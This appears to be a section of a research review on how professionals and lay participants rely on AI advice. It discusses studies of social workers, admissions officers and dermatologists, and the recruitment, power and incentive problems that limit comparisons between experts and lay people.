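In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) compared forecasts by 581 qualified social workers with those of ChatGPT v3.5, which is now several generations old. Both answered the same questions about what happened next in the same 12 referrals. ChatGPT's average Brier score was 0.42 and the social workers' was 0.49, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.065).

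The paper reports that ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, though its table, which gives scores to two decimal places, shows a tie at 0.34 on one of them. The table also gives the most accurate social worker on that referral a score of 0.40, which is impossible if the average was 0.34, because lower scores are better. ChatGPT did clearly worse than the social workers on the remaining referral, which was about possible sexual exploitation (0.66 against 0.48).

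The social workers, who averaged 0.49, probably knew more than a comparison with the guessing score of 0.5 suggests. That guessing score applies only to yes-or-no questions, and two of the questions about each referral had four possible answers. Someone who gave each of the four answers a 25% chance would score 0.75 under the usual formula.

Individual scores ranged from 0.22 to 1.55, so many social workers were more accurate than ChatGPT and others were much less accurate. The best weight to put on its forecasts would have varied just as widely. If a person and the AI are equally accurate, and their errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight is 0.5. A more accurate model would warrant more weight, and these old results are a poor guide to how much social workers should rely on a current model.

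The study did not measure reliance, because the social workers never saw ChatGPT's answers. It also had no lay participants, so it can't show whether social workers forecast better than people without training. Many questions were about what the agency would do, such as whether it would hold a strategy meeting, and answering them well takes as much knowledge of local practice as of children's safety.

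The same social workers also overestimated the chance of almost everything they forecast. *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?* (Wilkins and Meindl, 2023) analysed all 21,193 of their forecasts. Events they rated as more likely did happen more often, but they were least accurate about the events they considered likely. If an AI does not share this tendency to overestimate, social workers should rely on it more than the noise in their forecasts alone would justify.

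Part of the overestimation may come from the survey's design, because nobody told participants that the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 100%. The thousands of forecasts also concern only 12 referrals, so a few unusual families could affect the results. Overestimation also occurs outside social work. Wilkins and Meindl cite data from 1950 in which it rained only half the time when weather forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more.

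### Confidence that exceeds skill

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment that offers a close parallel to the model's overconfident expert. The 455 participants, recruited through Prolific, made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest a retirement account. They chose an option, usually saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Nobody learned which answers were right.

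The researchers classed as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. They did not check anyone's credentials, so the study is about perceived expertise. The table covers the last two decisions of people who had received advice on every question.

| | Perceived experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first answer (0 to 100) | 70 | 47 |
| First answer right | 65% | 61% |
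| Switched to the AI's recommendation | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Final answer right | 78% | 90% |

The perceived experts were much more confident than the others but only slightly more accurate at first, and their final accuracy was 12 points lower. If hardly anyone switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the perceived experts' relative AI reliance, the share of the AI's corrections they accepted, would have been about 37%, compared with about 74% for everyone else.

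The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment could not show any benefit from scepticism. The less confident participants might have followed wrong advice just as readily. Some refusals were also harmless, because each question had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to participants who had already chosen the other.

In a second group, the AI withheld its advice on two earlier questions, chosen at random. Perceived experts in this group accepted 53.3% of recommendations on the last two decisions, compared with 38.2% among perceived experts who always got advice. Everyone else accepted slightly fewer recommendations if the AI had withheld advice earlier (68.1%) than if it had always given it.

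The perceived experts' resistance seems to have grown during the experiment. Before the AI had withheld any advice, perceived experts in the two groups accepted corrections to their wrong answers about equally often (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% in the group with abstention and 41% in the group with constant advice. The abstention group had learned from the instructions that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, which may have contributed to this gap.

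The researchers propose that judging each recommendation takes effort and that confident people tire of it. Perceived experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no recommendation. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

Measured accuracy did not predict who responded well to abstention, and the researchers conclude that people's belief in their own competence matters more than competence itself. The results fit that conclusion, but six questions at most per person is a crude test of skill. The researchers also expect real professionals to respond as the perceived experts did, because professionals tend to be confident. But professionals may have the skill to justify that confidence, in which case some of their resistance would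 be reasonable.

### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Lee and colleagues tested how much a score influences experienced professionals in their real work. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's chance of admission. Two models produced the scores. They used the same method and were about equally accurate, but were trained on different years of past decisions and gave 73% of applicants different scores. A computer randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

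If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the higher of their two scores was shown. Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on decisions.

The result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect, because few applicants got in. Among those with two different scores, the university admitted about 4% when officers saw the lower score. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

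Lee and colleagues also tested whether the effect was stronger when the two scores were further apart. The admission rates in their table show that it has the wrong sign for every comparison in which the first model gave the higher score. With the signs corrected, applicants whose scores were three steps apart were admitted more often when officers saw the higher score, whichever model it came from, but those whose scores were five steps apart were admitted less often. Officers who relied on the scores would not produce such an erratic pattern, so the correction does not overturn the main conclusion.

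The officers saw one number, with no margin of error and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment does not show how professionals respond to stated uncertainty, despite the paper's title. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or valued it but treated small differences as unimportant. Lee and colleagues point out that their design can't separate these explanations.

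The officers had good reasons to give the score little weight. They could read recommendation letters that the models never had, and they had to consider the university's priorities for the whole class. The models had also learned to predict the admissions office's past decisions, so they probably shared many of its biases. A score whose errors are correlated with the officers' own adds little to their judgement. It is impossible to say whether the officers gave the score the right weight, because there is no correct answer to check an admission decision against.

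## How do recruitment criteria limit what the findings show?

Few experiments on reliance recruit people who make the decision for a living, as the admissions officers do. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers. They categorized the other two under "Domain/AI Users", which does not separate knowledge of the subject from experience with AI. In about 45% of the papers, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

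These figures depend on how Raees and Papangelis chose the papers. They searched the SCOPUS database in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library, a computing collection, that December. Their search for work since 2018 that used terms such as "appropriate reliance" and "over-reliance" returned 729 results. They kept only full, peer-reviewed papers with experiments on human decisions, and dropped those that measured accuracy, agreement or switching without measuring whether reliance was appropriate. That last criterion would have excluded Grimon and Mills's trial, which measured injuries to children. The figure of 20 in 22 therefore describes one branch of computing research. Experts are more common in medical research, and most of the medical experiments compared earlier in this report recruited clinicians.

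### What each criterion selects

Researchers who do want experts need a rule for deciding who counts as one. Each common rule picks out a different population.

| Criterion | Who qualifies | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| A degree | Educated people, whatever their work | Practice, and knowledge of the subject if the degree is in another field |
| A current job | Today's workforce, including newcomers | Skill at the particular task |
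| Years of practice | People who stayed in the profession | What they learned in that time |
| Experience with the tool | Staff of agencies that adopted it | Knowledge of the subject apart from the tool |
| Self-reported occupation | Platform users who say they have the job | Whether they have it, and how well they do it |
| Student status | People still in training | Judgement gained from real cases |

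Recruitment criteria can also exclude domain experts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on AI-generated medical information, required participants to have an undergraduate degree, some familiarity with data analysis and experience with language models. It excluded anyone in a medical occupation so that participants would engage with the AI's answers instead of relying on their own knowledge. The results describe educated Americans who are comfortable with technology, and can't show how a nurse would use the same answers.

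Selecting participants by their current job is the right approach for an agency that wants to know how its present staff will use a new tool. Current job is a less reliable guide to skill, since nearly half of the human resources employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment did not work in recruitment.

Experienced social workers are also the ones who stayed in the job. If those who find risk decisions distressing tend to leave, veterans will differ from newcomers even if nobody learned anything on the job. A single survey can't separate the effects of learning from those of departures, but following the same workers over time would.

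Screeners' experience with the tool is hard to match in a lay group, since nobody outside Allegheny County's hotline has used the AFST at work. Researchers could give lay participants a few hundred practice cases first. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from screeners' knowledge of families or their knowledge of patterns in the score.

Studies differ in how they classify students. Portela and colleagues counted criminology students as domain experts, while medical students were the least experienced group in Hedman and colleagues' study. For a child welfare task, social work students would be a poor choice for either group. They already know part of the subject, so using them as lay participants would shrink any difference from professionals, and they have handled too few real cases to serve as experts.

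### Self-reported professionals and borrowed answers

Platforms such as Prolific let researchers filter participants by occupation, but the filters rely mainly on self-reports. Relying on self-reports is riskiest when the occupation is rare. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) found that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers misrepresented themselves to qualify for studies, and that false claims can make up much of the sample when researchers recruit a rare group.

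Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000 users are social workers, and 2% of the other 990 falsely say they are. About 20 of the 30 people who say they are social workers would then be lay people, even though 98% of users told the truth. If social workers differ from lay people by 0.6 standard deviations on some measure of reliance, a study that recruited its experts by self-report would find a difference of about 0.2.

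Recent evidence suggests that impostors are a practical problem. Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, cite a review of 23 health studies in which researchers described ways to detect fraud. Researchers in 18 of the studies found impostors, who made up 3% to 94% of participants. These researchers may have checked because they already suspected fraud, so the range doesn't show how common impostors are in a typical study. Gray and colleagues recommend asking health professionals for proof of registration.

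Two studies of software professionals screened participants without such proof. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) compared each Prolific participant's stated role, years of experience and use of AI, and excluded people whose answers did not fit the target group. This check can catch people who misrepresent themselves carelessly, but it misses those whose false answers are consistent. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) added screening questions but sent the same survey link to Prolific users and professional mailing lists, so the researchers can't check whether answers differed between the two sources.

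A genuine participant may also hand the work to a chatbot. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of surveyed participants from a popular platform said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants as using a language model.

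A much larger study found less evidence of AI-written survey responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. The participants also had high approval ratings, so they were probably more reliable than average.

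Some of the disagreement concerns programs that complete whole surveys by themselves. Westwood built one that gave coherent, humanlike answers and evaded detection (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its users over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific. Westwood's demonstration shows that this kind of fraud is possible, but not that it is common.

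Participants who secretly ask a chatbot for help pose a particular problem for research on reliance. Their "unaided" first answers come partly from an AI, so relative AI reliance measures how readily they replace one AI's answer with another's. This alone could make lay participants look as skilled as experts. How often it happens in reliance experiments is unknown, because most of the evidence concerns written answers, while most of these experiments ask people to choose an option or move a slider. The Catalan experiment ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so its participants could not have used it.

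### Why people take part

Professionals and crowd workers usually join studies for different reasons. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists without offering payment, most of them through a single email to members of a German professional association. Doctors who volunteer for such a study may be unusually curious about AI or unusually keen to show its limits, and either motive could change how much they rely on it.

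The Justice Department in Catalonia invited its own staff to take part, so they may also have wanted to appear competent or to support a kind of tool that their department uses. If so, their frequent revisions partly reflect their relationship with the department, which lay participants did not have.

Crowd workers mostly take part for money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. A base payment appears in 83 papers and a bonus in 52, and researchers seldom explained how they set the amount. Kaur and colleagues warn that payment can replace the stakes of the decision as a participant's main motive.

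Participants paid a flat fee have a reason to answer quickly, and the quickest response depends on when they see the AI's advice. If they see it after giving their own answer, they save time by leaving that answer alone, which looks like under-reliance when the advice is right. Accepting the advice is quicker when it is shown from the start, and this looks like over-reliance when the advice is wrong. Hurried crowd workers could therefore seem more sceptical than professionals in the first design and more trusting in the second.

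A bonus for accuracy motivates participants to try harder and makes their goal clear. Many studies leave that goal unclear. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of decisions with AI. Researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in 39 of them, but participants had received enough information to work out the best decision in only 10 of those 39.

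Suppose a social worker and a lay participant both believe that a child has a 30% chance of coming to harm, and nobody has told them how the researchers will score their answers. The social worker considers missing a child in danger four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, so she should investigate whenever the chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The lay participant considers the two mistakes equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. The social worker therefore investigates and the lay participant doesn't, although they agree about the risk. If the tool had labelled the case "low risk" and the child stayed safe, the social worker's decision would count as under-reliance on the tool.

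A social worker's greater fear of missing a child at risk may come from her job, where she might have to defend her decision if the child were hurt. A lay participant risks a small bonus at most. But social workers are not accountable for made-up cases either, so an experiment can also fail to show a difference that exists at work. Researchers could test the effect of accountability by telling a random half of each group that they will have to justify their decisions to a supervisor.

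Exclusions change the groups again after recruitment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* excluded 83 of 275 people (30%) for failing screening or attention checks, and Küper and colleagues excluded 33 of 256 (13%). If researchers screen crowd workers strictly but keep every professional who takes part, they compare the most attentive lay people with all the professionals, including any who rushed.

### How small a difference can 29 experts reveal?

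Experts are hard to recruit, so their groups are usually small. Portela and colleagues' main comparison had 29 domain experts and, in the second round, 129 lay participants who saw the prediction. The smallest difference such a study can reliably detect, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 × √(1/29 + 1/129) ≈ 0.58.

The square root, about 0.21, is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that scores vary equally in both groups and leaves out the extra uncertainty from using only 11 cases.

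This study could easily miss a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers often call moderate. If the true difference were 0.3, the study would produce a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. An observed difference of 0.3 would not be significant, and the data would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. The study could then report "no significant difference" between experts and lay people even if experts had a large advantage.

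Recruiting more lay participants would barely reduce the smallest difference the study could detect. It would still be about 0.52 with 2,000 lay participants and the same 29 experts, but would fall to 0.37 with 100 experts and the original 129 lay participants. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people in each group.

Learning whether a prediction helps experts more than lay people is even harder, because it takes four groups instead of two. If Portela and colleagues had split both of their groups in half, the difference between the two gains would have had to reach about 1.15 standard deviations to be detected, twice the original figure. This is one reason so few studies support firm conclusions about expertise, even when they include experts.

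### Two lay experiments on public decisions

Lay samples can still answer some questions about public decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) recruited 2,140 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants decided whether to release defendants before trial or approve government loans for home improvements.

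A risk score can change such decisions by changing how risky someone thinks a defendant is or how much risk they will tolerate. If a participant would normally release a defendant she thinks has a 30% chance of reoffending, but detains him after using a score that leaves her estimate unchanged, the score has lowered her tolerance. Green and Chen separated the two effects by comparing decisions at the same level of perceived risk, with and without a score.

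The score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they used those predictions. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%.

Two earlier experiments on simulated sentencing, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, found that a risk score changed sentences. As Green and Chen point out, those experiments could not show whether the score had changed people's estimates of risk or how much importance they gave to risk. Green and Chen were able to isolate the cause, but their participants, unlike judges, don't make such decisions.

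Green and Chen's experiment disproves the general assumption that a score improves predictions without changing people's priorities. They acknowledge that it does not show that judges or loan officers would react the same way. They give reasons to expect some similarity, including evidence that judges share many of lay people's biases and that financial professionals can be even more averse to losses than lay people. But it is hard to infer the size of an effect from shared biases. More loss-averse professionals might show an effect larger than 8.3%, while judges who dislike risk scores, as some do, might show a smaller one.

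A second experiment on Mechanical Turk used records from St. Louis and asked participants which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing, which offers long-term support. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. Some participants favoured the household more likely to become homeless again without the place, while others favoured the one more likely to do well with it.

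Seeing predictions seems to have changed which of these aims people chose. Among participants with a clear preference, 65% of those who had already seen predicted outcomes (82 of 126) favoured the household likely to do well, compared with 34% of those who had not (12 of 35). The researchers assigned the earlier tasks at random, so the predictions probably caused the difference, although the second group was small.

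The researchers tested no caseworkers and called for the experiment to be repeated with them. Nobody had told the participants which aim to pursue, whereas American homelessness policy is to prioritise by risk, so caseworkers with a settled rule may be harder to sway. But agencies are often judged by how many families return to homelessness, so predictions might instead push caseworkers away from the official rule. The experiment with lay participants identifies an effect to look for in caseworkers, but it can't show which of these would happen.

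Green and Chen defend lay experiments as an early test. By the time there is evidence about how experts use a real tool, the tool has usually affected people for years, while a lay experiment can reveal some problems before an agency adopts it. Researchers can also show lay participants deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify for real families. Large samples also let researchers detect small effects, such as a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations with two groups of 500.

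These are good reasons to start with lay people when the effect comes from something most people share, such as a tendency to focus on the number on the screen. They do not apply when the effect depends on knowledge. Crowd workers cannot show whether a social worker would recognise that a string of reports came from a custody dispute. Mechanical Turk has also become a less dependable source of lay participants since Green and Chen's experiment. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack responding to reviewer and editor concerns* describes a 2025 test by Kay in which people rated contradictory statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of such pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Prolific competes with Mechanical Turk, but the heavy chatbot use that other researchers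 found on Mechanical Turk also suggests that its data have become less dependable.

### Dermatologists and art periods

Küper and colleagues compared dermatologists with lay people from an earlier experiment. The dermatologists rated 24 sets of images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw a simulated AI's rating and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24, and participants knew it was about 80% accurate.

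They hardly used the AI's predictions. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI would have given them 79%. They accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections (relative AI reliance) and kept 85.6% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance).

The second figure mostly reflects the dermatologists' reluctance to change their answers, rather than skill at catching errors. They gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the AI was wrong, a higher rate than the 10% at which they accepted its corrections. The scoring may explain that gap, because ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. A doctor who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion therefore lost a right answer, while one who moved from 45 to 55 gained nothing. On a measure that does not depend on these cut-offs, the dermatologists moved slightly further toward right advice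 than toward wrong advice, but only about a tenth of the way in either case.

In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less. But years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 50, did not correlate significantly with accuracy before or after the advice. Selecting experts by years of practice would therefore have picked out doctors who were harder to influence but no more accurate.

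In the lay experiment, *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance* by Küper and Krämer, 250 participants matched works of art to their periods. Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists accepted fewer of the AI's corrections than these participants did and kept more of their own right answers. The researchers suggest that expertise, higher stakes and lower trust in the AI may explain these differences.

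The comparison can't separate these explanations because the task changed along with the participants. Someone who mistakes a Baroque painting for a Renaissance one may have been guessing, while a dermatologist who misjudges a lesion may have seen a feature that usually means cancer. The dermatologist has a better reason to keep her answer, but relative AI reliance counts both errors the same way. She might accept corrections about paintings as readily as anyone else.

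The other explanations are uncertain too. No patient's health depended on the dermatologists' ratings, so any effect of higher stakes must have come from habits formed at work. Trust also explains little of the variation in reliance among the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues report that it accounted for up to 24%, but the test statistic they give for relative AI reliance implies about 6%.

A cleaner experiment would give both tasks to both groups, with equally accurate advice and the same pay. Suppose lay people accepted 45% of the AI's corrections on both tasks, while dermatologists accepted 10% on skin lesions and 45% on paintings. The dermatologists' resistance would be specific to their own subject, as one would expect if it came from expertise or confidence in that expertise. If they also accepted only 10% on paintings, the cause would more likely be a general distrust of AI or some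 other trait of doctors who answer unpaid surveys.
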